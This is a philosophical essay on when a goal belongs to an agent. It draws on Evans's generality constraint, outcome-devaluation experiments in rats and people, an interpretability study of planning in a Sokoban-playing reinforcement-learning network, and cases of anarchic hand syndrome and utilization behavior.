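Even reasoning can use a goal without parts, since anyone can infer q from p and "if p then q" without knowing what p is made of. Other inferences depend on the parts. From "the box is on the square" and "whatever is on the square blocks the door", it follows that the box blocks the door, but only a reasoner that represents the box and the square separately can see why. Evans has this kind of inference in mind. Structure and availability often go together because the more kinds of reasoning can use a goal,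 the more likely the goal is to have parts.

The two demands also require different evidence. If an engineer finds that changing one number inside a network switches its goal from the box to the crate, she has some evidence that the goal has parts, but she still has to find out which processes use the goal. Showing that many parts of a language model can use the contents of J-space would not show whether those contents have parts.

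### How many combinations are enough?

Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's statement of the generality constraint is closer to a template than to a single principle. To apply it, a philosopher has to settle what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having it, and which other combinations of concepts the thinker must be able to form. Consistently demanding answers make the constraint implausible even for people, while consistently easy ones make it so weak that little follows from it.

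Evans left room for a weaker reading. He limited the constraint to predicates that suit their subjects, so someone who can think that two is prime probably need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that people's actual thoughts only approximately meet.

Elisabeth Camp rejects the first of these limits. She argues that "Caesar is a prime number" is absurd but still expresses a thought. We can draw inferences from it, and listeners rely on inferences from such sentences when they interpret metaphors, including Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". She sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with these inferential connections has truth conditions.

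Camp may well be right about thoughts, but a goal needs more than inferential connections, because it has to give the system some way to tell success from failure. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from John Searle. Most people know roughly what it would take for "Obama passed the health care bill" to be true. They can see that "The health care bill passed Obama" is grammatical, but without a context they have no idea what would make it true. An aide told to make it true wouldn't know how to start or when to stop. The philosopher Charles Travis argues that if having a thought requires grasping its truth conditions, ordinary people don't satisfy the generality constraint. For goals, it makes sense to keep the demanding standard for having one but require the system to be able to form fewer combinations.

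Camp's other proposal is easier to apply to goals. She holds that a creature can think something only if it can think it independently of any particular stimulus. Similarly, a robot that could aim at the box on the square only while looking at the box would have a much less useful goal than one that could set out from the next room to find it.

Some representations cannot be freely recombined, even when every combination makes sense. People and many animals can roughly compare quantities without counting. Psychologists call the states behind this ability analog magnitude representations, and their accuracy depends on the ratio between the quantities. A pigeon might be able to represent 40 pecks as fewer than 50, and 49 as fewer than 70, but not 49 as fewer than 50. Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that such states violate the generality constraint and so do not have the kind of content that concepts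 have.

One possible reply is that the pigeon has no separate representations of 49 and 50 to combine, only two blurred and largely overlapping ones. Either way, the gap seems too small to disqualify a goal from being the pigeon's own. A pigeon that aimed at the larger of two piles of grain could use this goal in many situations, even if it couldn't tell which pile was larger when they were nearly equal. Failing on close comparisons only limits how precise its goals can be.

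Carruthers proposes a much weaker version of the generality constraint. To think that a is F, a creature must be able to think that b is F for some other b, and that a is G for some other G, but it doesn't have to be able to combine its concepts in every possible way. He grants that people can combine any concept with any other, but he attributes this to a talent for creative supposition, which first appears in pretend play, such as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. He argues that only a creature that already had beliefs and made plans could benefit from supposing things, so supposition can't be what makes a creature capable of thought.

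Carruthers's best candidates among insects are honeybees. Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them at random places and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction they would have taken from the hive, then flew in loops, and finally headed straight for the hive, or for the feeder and then the hive. Carruthers argues that to fly straight to the feeder, they needed something like a map that let them work out a new route from whatever landmark they had reached. On this reading, a bee can combine the same destination with many different starting points.

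Bees may also combine what they learn from other bees with what they know about places. In an experiment that Carruthers describes, James and Carol Gould trained one group of bees to feed on a boat in the middle of a lake and another to feed on the shore. When the Goulds made the food at both sites much richer, both groups danced in the hive to advertise it. Many bees flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake. As the researchers moved the boat toward the far shore, more bees set out for it, so they weren't simply unwilling to cross water. Nobody replicated the result for many years, until another team found the same effect while studying how bees measure distance.

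The Australian digger wasp is a useful contrast. Carruthers (2009) reports in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the female builds a tower over her nest and stops when it is three of her own body lengths high. She may therefore have a state that represents the right height. But when an experimenter buries the tower in sand, which makes it useless, she doesn't adjust what she builds, and she cannot make even minor repairs. Carruthers suggests that she may perceive the tower without thinking about it.

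In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies that bees do not meet the generality constraint either. The dispute is partly about how much the constraint should demand, since bees could satisfy Carruthers's version and still fall far short of Evans's. The radar tracks are decent evidence that a bee's destination isn't tied to one route, but much weaker evidence that bees can think about a feeder in ways unrelated to flying to it.

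Imogen Dickie takes a position between these two. She objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. On her version, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think of a as having a reasonable range of other properties, and of a reasonable range of other things as being F.

### What an intention needs

Planning can determine what range of combinations it is reasonable to require an agent to represent if it is to have an intention. Before the warehouse robot can get the box onto the square, it may have to move a crate that is already there, so it must be able to represent the crate on the square. It may also have to lift the box off a shelf, so it must be able to represent the box on the shelf. A robot that could represent neither situation could hardly plan around them. An agent with an intention must therefore be able to represent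 the combinations that could come up as means, obstacles or alternatives to what it intends. The robot doesn't have to be able to aim at putting the square on the box.

This requirement is stronger than Carruthers's version. The heating controller satisfies his version with just two rooms and two temperatures, and nobody would credit it with intentions for that. If the bedroom window is open, the controller can't aim to have it closed, because it can represent only rooms and temperatures. A controller that could represent the window would still need to make its goals available to something besides the boiler.

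A goal with no parts can play some role in planning. The household robot may have learned that a trip to the dock turns its battery signal off, and it can plan a route there. But if the dock breaks, it can't work out from the signal that a spare battery in the cupboard would also turn it off. It can use only means it has already learned to connect with the signal. The goal could still be the robot's own, since so many of its processes use it, but it doesn't meet Bratman's expectation that an agent with an intention will look for new means when the old ones fail.

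Evans's tests for the two speakers suggest how to check whether a robot's goals have parts. A robot with a separate routine for every arrangement of boxes, crates, squares and shelves could get all of them right. So to test for shared parts, an engineer could teach it to put a barrel on the shelf and then ask it to put the barrel on the square. If its goals share parts, it should manage this without further training, as long as it can grip and carry the barrel.

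## Lever-pressing rats, a Sokoban network and goals that can be revalued

Evans's rat could act on its sickness only by refusing the food that caused it. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) showed that real rats are a little more flexible. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press less after the food has made it sick, even if pressing had nothing to do with the sickness.

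Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat pellets it hasn't worked for and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat comes to avoid the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. The experimenter counts its presses and compares them with those of rats that still like the pellets.

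The experimenter withholds pellets during the test so that the rat has to rely on what it learned earlier. If pellets arrived, the rat might taste one, find it disgusting and learn on the spot not to press. Every rat slows down when pressing stops producing pellets, so the experimenter needs the comparison group to see the effect of the sickness.

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed an influential theory that predicts the sickness will have no effect. According to this theory, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so that the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing. The pellets build this connection, but the rat needs no internal state that represents them. If the pellets later become disgusting, the connection stays as strong as before.

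A drop in pressing is therefore evidence that the rat represents the pellets as the outcome of pressing, and that this representation has combined with something the rat learned on another occasion. Stich's speaker could not combine her stored rule of grammar with her other beliefs in this way. The rat might not be reasoning, since a link from the lever to the pellets and another from the pellets to nausea could be enough to reduce its pressing. But even these two links would let information from outside the task affect what the rat does for the pellets.

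Adams and Dickinson controlled for simpler explanations. Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. One group then learned to dislike the earned food, and the control group learned to dislike the free food. All the rats had therefore been sick and disliked a food they knew from training, but those that disliked the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

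### Brief and extended training

Adams had tried the procedure a year earlier without success. Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that those rats trained for five days, and that the ones that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed as much as the others. The rats in the 1981 experiments earned only 100 rewards each. They got the first 50 for one press each and the rest for an average of nine presses each.

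In 1982 Adams directly tested whether the amount of training made the difference. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, always at one press per pellet. He then gave half of each group free pellets followed by lithium chloride, and the other half no pellets and a harmless injection of salt water. Among the rats trained with 100 pellets, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those without it, but the aversion made no clear difference among the rats trained with 500.

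The heavily trained rats had learned that the pellets were bad. When pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, however much training they had received. Until then, the heavily trained rats' dislike of the pellets had not affected their pressing. Psychologists call such behavior a habit, and they call behavior that does respond to devaluation goal-directed.

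Adams then investigated what produces the habit. He first had rats press about 500 times for only 100 pellets. Rats that did this over two days still responded to devaluation, but rats that took ten days did not, so the number of presses alone could not explain the change.

In another experiment, a low-training group earned 100 rewards and a high-training group earned 500. A third group pressed about as often as the low-training group but also received free rewards, so that its total exposure matched the high-training group's. Only the low-training group responded to devaluation. This suggests that getting used to the food matters, in addition to practice in working for it.

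Extended training doesn't always produce habits. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same food, one far more than the other, and a third response for a different food. Devaluation reduced the heavily trained response as much as the moderately trained one. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that rats with several things to do keep noticing how their actions affect what they get. Similarly, in Nelson's own experiments, heavily trained rats responded to devaluation again when a change in the size or schedule of the reward disrupted their steady pressing.

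Even when pressing has become a habit, the rat may still represent the pellets. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in heavily trained rats, devaluing the pellets reduced their pressing again. Nelson concludes that training had suppressed rather than erased the rats' knowledge of what pressing produces. If so, a represented goal can remain intact while something blocks its former control over behavior.

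### Knowledge that reaches only some behavior

Devaluing a food can affect one of the behaviors an animal uses to get it without affecting another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever for devalued pellets but made fewer visits to the magazine, the recess where the pellets arrive. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that heavily trained mice kept pressing a lever after devaluation but licked less and checked for the reward less often. The visits may not be goal-directed, since a simple association between the magazine and food might explain them, but what these animals had learned about the food still affected only part of what they did to get it.

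Sickness may also have no effect on pressing until the rat tastes the food again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and were then made sick with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. The only rats that pressed less were those that had tasted the sugar water again before the test. If the sickness had simply taught the rats that sugar water leads to illness, one pairing should have been enough to reduce their pressing without another taste.

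Balleine and Dickinson propose that the sickness leaves a hidden association, which makes the sugar water taste bad the next time. The rat has to experience that bad taste before the sugar water loses its value as something to work for. Similarly, a man who was sick after eating oysters might order them again a month later and discover only when the plate arrives that he can't bear to eat them.

Rescorla challenged this with experiments in which rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After one reward was paired with sickness just once, the rats did less of the action that had earned it, without tasting the reward again. Balleine and colleagues think the difference lies in how close an action is to the food. To test this, they trained 16 rats to earn sugar water by pressing a lever and pulling a chain in a fixed order. Half had to press the lever first, and half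 had to pull the chain first. Eight rats received lithium chloride right after a session with sugar water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the drink.

The next day, with no sugar water on offer, the rats that had been sick right away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection right away, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

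So a failed devaluation test can be misleading. Without the extra taste, an experimenter might have called the first action a habit, even though the rat would have performed it less once it learned how the sugar water now tasted. Whether other information can change a goal depends on the form of the information and the behavior the experimenter measures.

### Five failures to overtrain people

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people with this method. By 2018 only one published experiment had shown that extended training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn snacks and then ate their fill of one. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports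 five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of them using Tricomi's task.

In their first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a white rectangle on one side of a screen warned of an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had two training trials with each stimulus and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist that was still connected. The amount of training did not significantly affect this pattern.

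The second experiment used unpleasant noises and three groups of 24 people, who had 4, 48 or 96 training trials per stimulus. Responses to the devalued warning fell by 79 points on average. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with 48 trials. In a third experiment, people had to respond quickly to pictures they had seen 32 or 160 times, and responding to some of these pictures now lost them points. Again, the extra training did not strengthen habits.

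These results show how easily new information can change what people do in the laboratory. The students needed only to see an electrode disconnected and hear what that meant, whereas the rats in the 1991 experiments had to taste the sugar water again. The results don't rule out habits in people, though. Even 96 trials is very little compared with years of driving home the same way, and the statistical evidence against an effect of training was weak or absent in both the shock and the noise experiments.

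An action that continues after its outcome is devalued is not necessarily a habit. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a human test from earlier studies and found that participants knew about the outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled their seemingly habitual responses. Someone may keep pressing because she misunderstood the instructions or thinks the old rule still applies.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

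Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a version played on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. It therefore helps to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

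Bush and colleagues trained a neural network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The network is "model-free", meaning that it was built without a separate component to predict what each move would do to the board. It has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Networks of this kind were already known to play better when given extra time before moving, but a large stock of rules of thumb could have explained the improvement.

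To look for plans, the researchers trained probes on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were not just computing the solution themselves. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

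The paths also changed as a plan would. In one example, the arrows first marked an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In another, the network reassigned a box to a different target. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the probes' predictions of the player's later moves became steadily more accurate.

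To test whether the arrows affected the network's moves, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short solution, which the network normally chose, and a similar but longer one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the beginning of the long route as part of the plan. They redirected the player's own route in 200 puzzles and a box's route in another 200. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size to the activations in random directions.

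| Layer changed | Player's route: planned change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes varied widely in how well they worked, but the planned ones worked much better in every column except boxes in the first layer, where the advantage was smaller. The decoded plans clearly influence what the network does. They aren't available for speech, because the network, unlike a language model that plans a rhyme, produces no language. But they are available for something like reasoning, if comparing routes and replacing a bad one counts as that.

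However, these interventions changed the means but not the outcome. Each successful attempt still ended with all four boxes on targets. The result is strong evidence that the network represents a plan, but less direct evidence that some state in it represents the outcome. Still, paths that grow backward from the targets would be hard to explain if nothing in the network marked the targets as where boxes should go.

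### How to devalue a target

Bush and colleagues report no devaluation test in the main part of their paper. They did show the network unfamiliar boards, including some where walls appeared or disappeared during play, and its plans adapted. But adding or removing a wall changes which routes work without changing the value of reaching the destination.

A devaluation test would be harder to arrange for the network than for a rat. The network receives a description of the board but no information about how much a full target is worth. Reward affects it only during training, by changing its weights. Once the weights are fixed, there is no obvious way to signal to the network that a full target has lost value.

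*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a much simpler case, a computer simulation of the rat experiments. The simulated animal earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food magazine. The simulation then changed the food's reward to −1, as if the food had been poisoned, and finally tested whether the animal still pressed the lever.

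Researchers could first train a Sokoban network on boards with equally valuable red and blue targets. They would then need to make red targets bad without letting the network practice pushing boxes toward or away from them. They could do this by training it further on boards where a box already stands on a red target, and penalizing it for as long as the box stays there, whatever the player does. Finally, they would fix the weights, return to ordinary boards and see whether the network favored blue targets.

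This further training would change weights that also control pushing, so a drop in pushes toward red targets might come from general disruption. To check for this, a second network could receive the same amount of training with a penalty attached to something irrelevant, like the free food in Adams and Dickinson's control group. If the probes also showed arrows running to the blue targets before the player had moved, the training on red targets would have changed the plan and not just the last few pushes.

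A network that failed might have only a habit, or it might need to learn the lesson in another way, perhaps by pushing one box onto a red target and receiving the penalty. Some rats similarly have to taste the food again. But that push could also teach the network directly that pushing toward red is bad, so the experimenters would have to check whether the lesson carried over to red targets in places it had never pushed toward.

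### If a system has only one task

The network does nothing except play Sokoban, so any process in it that could use the goal of getting boxes onto targets is part of playing Sokoban. If that were enough to make the goal globally available, a thermostat would meet the condition too. Simple systems would then meet it so easily that we would learn nothing about them from it.

But a system with only one task can have more than one process that uses its goal. The heavily trained mice had a single task, getting a reward, and the reward's new value affected their licking but not their pressing. A Sokoban network could have one process that chooses targets and another that moves the player, with only the first responding to new information about red targets. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a goal is available throughout a system, even if the system has only one task.

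Global availability can be understood in two ways. On a repertoire-relative reading, a goal is globally available if most of the consumers the system actually has can use it. On a varied-uses reading, the goal must serve several different kinds of activity, so a system with only one kind of activity can't have a globally available goal.

The relative reading has the advantage that a system doesn't fail the condition just because it lacks abilities unrelated to its goals. A rat can't say that it wants a pellet, but that is because it can't speak at all. And if a system has no other processes that reason, speak or act, then its goal isn't cut off from any such processes.

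But on this reading, a goal can change owners without working any differently. Suppose a surgeon could remove the system that regulates a feverish patient's temperature and keep it running on its own, connected to a heater. Its target of 39 degrees was not the patient's own goal, but it would now be available to everything in the new device. Conversely, engineers could attach a Sokoban network to a large language model that cannot access the network's plans. A goal that had been available throughout the network would then be confined to one part of the combined system.

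A defender can accept both results. When a company sells one of its departments, the department's sales target may become the target of a whole new company, although no employee does anything differently. Whether a goal belongs to a whole depends on what the whole is, so it isn't strange that ownership can change this way. The drawback is that an observer learns nothing new from being told that the goal belongs to the whole device. Knowing the patient's wish to warm up helped a friend predict many different things the patient would do, but knowing the target of 39 degrees helps an observer predict only what the temperature control was already going to do.

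The varied-uses reading keeps this predictive value and fits Evans's idea of a belief that serves many distinct projects. But it is hard to say what counts as a distinct kind of activity. Pushing a box left and pushing it right are hardly two kinds, but walking to a box, choosing a target for it and clearing another box out of the way might be three, or three parts of one. The reading also risks implying that simple animals have no goals of their own if they do only a few things, however flexibly they do them.

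Philosophers who write about simple agents usually ask for less. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge argues that agency begins in organisms too simple for belief or even perception, with coordinated behavior that belongs to the whole organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, is active in this sense, whereas digestion is a process inside an animal. In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie also turns to simpler behavior, because accounts that begin with human intentions have trouble explaining elementary agency. Burge's view partly supports the relative reading, since something can act as a whole while being able to do very little. But a paramecium can swim without representing an outcome, so being an agent in this sense doesn't settle who owns a represented goal.

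In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) applies the idea of minimal agency to machines. He defends the common practice of using the word "agent" for systems trained by reinforcement learning but not for those trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with the correct answers attached. Both kinds learn to give different outputs to different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin separates them because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs are good for.

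Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency. He argues that systems that search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The Sokoban network is a borderline case, because it seems to search through the consequences of its moves but has no explicit model. If what it learned about boxes and walls amounts to a model, it comes close to acting for reasons within Sokoban. Even then, it might be unable to stop trying to fill targets if it learned something bad about full ones.

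It seems best to count only the consumers a system has, as the relative reading does, but to give a positive answer little weight when there are few of them. Integration then matters more, because a small repertoire doesn't make a test of integration any easier to pass. A rat in a chamber with one lever can do very little, but devaluation can still show whether its goal responds to something it learned outside the task.

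By this standard, the pellets are a fairly good candidate for the briefly trained rat's own goal, because its sickness changes how it works for them as well as whether it eats them. For the heavily trained rat, the pellets no longer control its lever-pressing, though they may still control its visits to the food magazine. The network's goal affects its choice of routes and targets, but nobody can say how well integrated the goal is without testing the goal's value.

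Researchers could also give the network a second game with the same boxes and targets, such as one where it has to block a rival player who is pushing the boxes. This would reveal more than adding an output that names the target the network is heading for, because an output trained on the network's plans is just another probe. If the network had learned from the first game that red targets were bad and stopped guarding them in the second with no further training, its knowledge of their value would no longer be tied to a single task.

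## Anarchic hand syndrome and goals in the motor system

Some people with brain damage have a hand that reaches for things they don't want, a condition called anarchic hand syndrome. Della Sala (2005), in *The anarchic hand*, describes a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. As they discussed her condition, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. A little later, as she begged the hand not to embarrass her any more, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and in the struggle the ice cream fell on the floor. She apologized and said the hand had a mind of its own.

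In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand makes complex, well-executed movements that look purposeful, but the patient says she didn't intend them and she can't stop them at will. Mrs GC, a patient of Della Sala's, hit her right hand and spoke to it angrily. Patients still know the hand is part of their body. In alien hand syndrome, strictly speaking, the hand feels as if it belongs to someone else, but many authors use that name for both conditions.

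The movements are easy to overinterpret. Della Sala mentions a patient whose left hand pressed another button as soon as his right hand had chosen a television channel. A button within reach might have been enough to trigger the press, though the movement may look like an attempt to get a different program. If these movements have represented goals, the goals could be as simple as having the button pressed or the ice cream in the hand.

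### One woman's left hand

Cardile, Campana and colleagues (2025), in *Post‑stroke disorders of ownership and agency, alien/anarchic hand syndrome*, followed a right-handed 68-year-old woman for eighteen months after a stroke. The stroke had damaged most of her corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain, and parts of the inner surface of her right hemisphere, which controls the left hand.

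Her left hand grasped nearby objects, groped repeatedly at her clothes and bed linen, and sometimes worked against her right hand. Once it tried to strangle her. She was frightened and confused, and immediately said that it had acted against her will and that she couldn't control it. She always recognized the hand as her own. To stop it, she held it down or talked to it as if it were another person.

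Four weeks after the stroke, she scored in the normal range on tests of language, memory and abstract reasoning, though she copied drawings badly and missed things on her left. So if the hand's goals did not enter her reasoning, an inability to reason does not explain why. After eighteen months the hand grasped things less often but still did so at meals, and her efforts to stop it only partly worked.

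Cardile and colleagues also reviewed published cases of stroke patients with a hand they couldn't control. They found 42 cases that met their criteria, and 34 of these patients recognized the hand as their own. Doctors followed 15 of the 42 patients for at least six months, and only two of those 15 recovered completely. Published cases may not be typical, since doctors are more likely to write about striking ones.

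### Utilization behavior

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described a related disorder in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). His patients, who had damage to one or both frontal lobes, felt compelled to grasp and use objects they saw or touched. Pacherie compares this disorder with the anarchic hand and recounts some of Lhermitte's cases. When Lhermitte put three pairs of glasses in front of one patient, one after another, the patient put on each pair and ended up wearing all three. Another patient heard that the apartment he was visiting was a museum. He began commenting on the pictures, then hammered a nail into the wall and hung a painting that had been on the floor.

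Patients with utilization behavior don't disown what they do. They told Lhermitte they had thought that they had to use the objects or that he wanted them to. Della Sala describes a patient who noticed an apple and a knife during a test, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner questioned him, he agreed that he had just finished a meal and said that the apple was probably the examiner's. He explained that he was eating it "because it is here".

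Some of Lhermitte's patients may have misunderstood him, since a doctor who silently puts glasses in front of someone seems to be asking for something. The psychologist Tim Shallice and colleagues addressed this problem in *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989). Their patient picked up and used irrelevant objects even when he was supposed to be doing something else and nobody had drawn his attention to them. He did this most in the short gaps between tasks. A misunderstood request can't explain this behavior, though the evidence comes from only one patient.

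### The four questions

Mrs GP can reason about her left hand's goal. When the hand moves toward the ice cream, she can conclude that her brother will be annoyed and that she should hold the hand back. But like Stich's linguist, she is reasoning from her own belief about that goal. The goal itself gives her no reason to look for ways of getting ice cream.

The goal also controls very little of her behavior. She begs the hand to stop and uses her other hand to fight it. If she wanted the ice cream herself, she might ask her brother for a taste or order one of her own.

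Other information has little effect on the goal. Mrs GP knows that fish bones aren't food, but that didn't stop her hand. However, Pacherie mentions a patient, MA, whose hand did respond to a spoken order. An examiner asked him to grip her fingers with his anarchic left hand, and he then couldn't let go, however hard he tried. When she ordered him to let go, he did so immediately. He had to understand the order before it could affect the process controlling his hand, so that process was not fully encapsulated, even though his own decision to let go had no effect on it.

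In *What if my left hand wants to grab a cookie*, Galluzzi, Boccia and Bottini (2026) used verbal orders and mirror therapy to treat a woman with a chronic anarchic hand. Her motor control improved, and the benefits lasted. Because she received both treatments, it is unclear which one helped, so the study adds only a little to the evidence from MA.

The goals in utilization behavior are much more widely available. The patient in the supposed museum talked about the pictures, chose one, and hung it with a hammer and nail. His beliefs about the apartment also affected what he did. The man with the apple could say what he was doing and give good reasons against it, but these reasons did not make him stop. In this respect his goal resembles that of the woman who keeps checking her front door.

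It is therefore more plausible that the man had the goal of eating the apple than that Mrs GP had the goal of getting the ice cream. But the sight of the apple might only have set off a chain of habits. An examiner could test this by leaving the apple on the desk and moving the knife to the next room. If the man went to look for a knife, this would be evidence that he had a goal and could reason about how to achieve it.

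### How does the patient know what the hand is after?

Mrs GP could report that her hand was going for the ice cream, but so could anyone else at the dinner. If she knew this only by watching the hand, as they did, her ability to report the goal is no evidence that the goal was hers.

Most of the evidence suggests that patients do learn about these goals by observation. Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, studied three patients and concluded that people with the syndrome are aware of the hand's movements as they happen and afterwards, but can't identify the source of the intention to move. This conclusion depends partly on interviews. When patients and examiners disagreed about a symptom, they discussed it until they agreed, which may have influenced how the patients described their experience.

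The woman whom Cardile's team followed also couldn't name an object in her left hand without seeing it, although she could describe its size and temperature. She had no such trouble with her right hand. It could likewise have been hard for her to report, without looking, what her left hand was reaching for.

One case may point the other way. *Sense of agency in health and disease* mentions a patient who said that his hand seemed to anticipate his intentions. It would make a movement, and afterwards he would feel a desire to make it. Perhaps the goal behind the movement reached the rest of his mind late. Or perhaps seeing his hand move gave him the desire instead.

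An experimenter could test this by placing several objects within reach of the anarchic hand and asking the patient which one it will take. A patient who could answer correctly before the hand moved would have some access to its goal. If she could answer only after seeing or feeling it move, her report would rest on observation. The experimenter would also have to check that she wasn't guessing that the hand would take the nearest object.

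Even direct access to the hand's goal would not make it hers. Someone who feels a sneeze coming knows about it before anyone else does, but may not want to sneeze. It is also unclear how directly people know their own intentions. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, discusses Carruthers's view that people know their own intentions only by interpreting themselves. If Carruthers is right, Mrs GP also has to interpret herself to know that she intends to apologize. That intention still differs from the hand's goal, because it guides her choice of words and she can give it up if her brother laughs.

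### What has gone wrong?

Della Sala's explanation involves two systems that control movement. One includes the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe, and helps turn intentions into movements. The other is further out on the side of the brain and produces movements in response to things in the environment. In an experiment he describes, monkeys pressed the same sequence of buttons either from memory or by following lights. Cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the outer system were more active when the monkeys followed the lights.

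Della Sala suggests that if the supplementary motor area on one side is damaged, nearby objects can trigger movements of the opposite hand that the patient can't suppress. Damage on both sides produces utilization behavior. Healthy people also respond to such triggers. For example, someone driving away for the weekend may turn toward the office by mistake, but she can correct herself as soon as she notices.

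An older explanation was that the syndrome results from damage to the corpus callosum, which cuts the left hand off from planning areas in the left hemisphere. If so, a right-handed person could have the syndrome only in the left hand, but Mrs GC was right-handed and had it in her right. Cardile's review found the syndrome in the right hand of 23 of the 42 patients, all of whom were right-handed. However, 33 of the 42 had damage to the corpus callosum, usually with damage elsewhere. In 1991, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed in *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand a longitudinal study* that damage to the corpus callosum alone causes a short-lived form of the syndrome and further frontal damage makes it chronic. Cardile's results broadly fit this proposal.

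The exact location of the damage may matter less than the connections it breaks. Pacella's three patients had almost no damaged gray matter in common, but the researchers estimated that all three had lost some of the same long-distance connections. They note that three patients are too few for statistical tests.

Poor inhibition helps explain why both kinds of patient act on unwanted or pointless triggers. But it can't explain why only patients with an anarchic hand disown what they do. Pacherie argues that these patients can still form intentions and notice when the hand's movements conflict with those intentions. Patients with utilization behavior have lost much of the ability to form their own intentions, so they have nothing to compare their actions with. When nothing around them prompts action, they tend to be inert and apathetic.

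This explains why patients disown some movements, but as with the addict's craving, disowning a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. The stronger reason to deny that the hand's goal is Mrs GP's own is that she never plans for it or weighs it against anything else. With better inhibition, she could stop the hand before it reached the ice cream, but that wouldn't make the goal any more hers.

### Motor representations and intentions

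Even ordinary movements depend on states that people can't use in reasoning. When a woman reaches for a mug, her motor system has to control how far her arm extends and how wide her fingers open. Philosophers and psychologists call the states that guide such movements motor representations. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that these states do much of what intentions do, in that they represent outcomes, such as grasping the mug, and coordinate movements in ways that normally bring those outcomes about.

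Butterfill and Sinigaglia nevertheless deny that motor representations are intentions. Their argument depends on the format of a representation, which is the way it encodes its content. For example, a line on a map and a set of written directions can represent the same route in different formats. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intentions can combine with beliefs and other intentions in reasoning.
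2. Representations can combine in this way only if they share a format.
3. Intentions have a propositional format, like that of a sentence, but motor representations have a format of their own.
4. Motor representations therefore can't combine with beliefs and intentions in reasoning, so they are not intentions.

The second step can be challenged, because people often reason from maps and sentences together. A defender could reply that people first put what the map shows into words. In *Twin Interface Problems*, Butterfill assumes that motor representations are isolated from reasoning, but is more tentative about whether their format explains this isolation.

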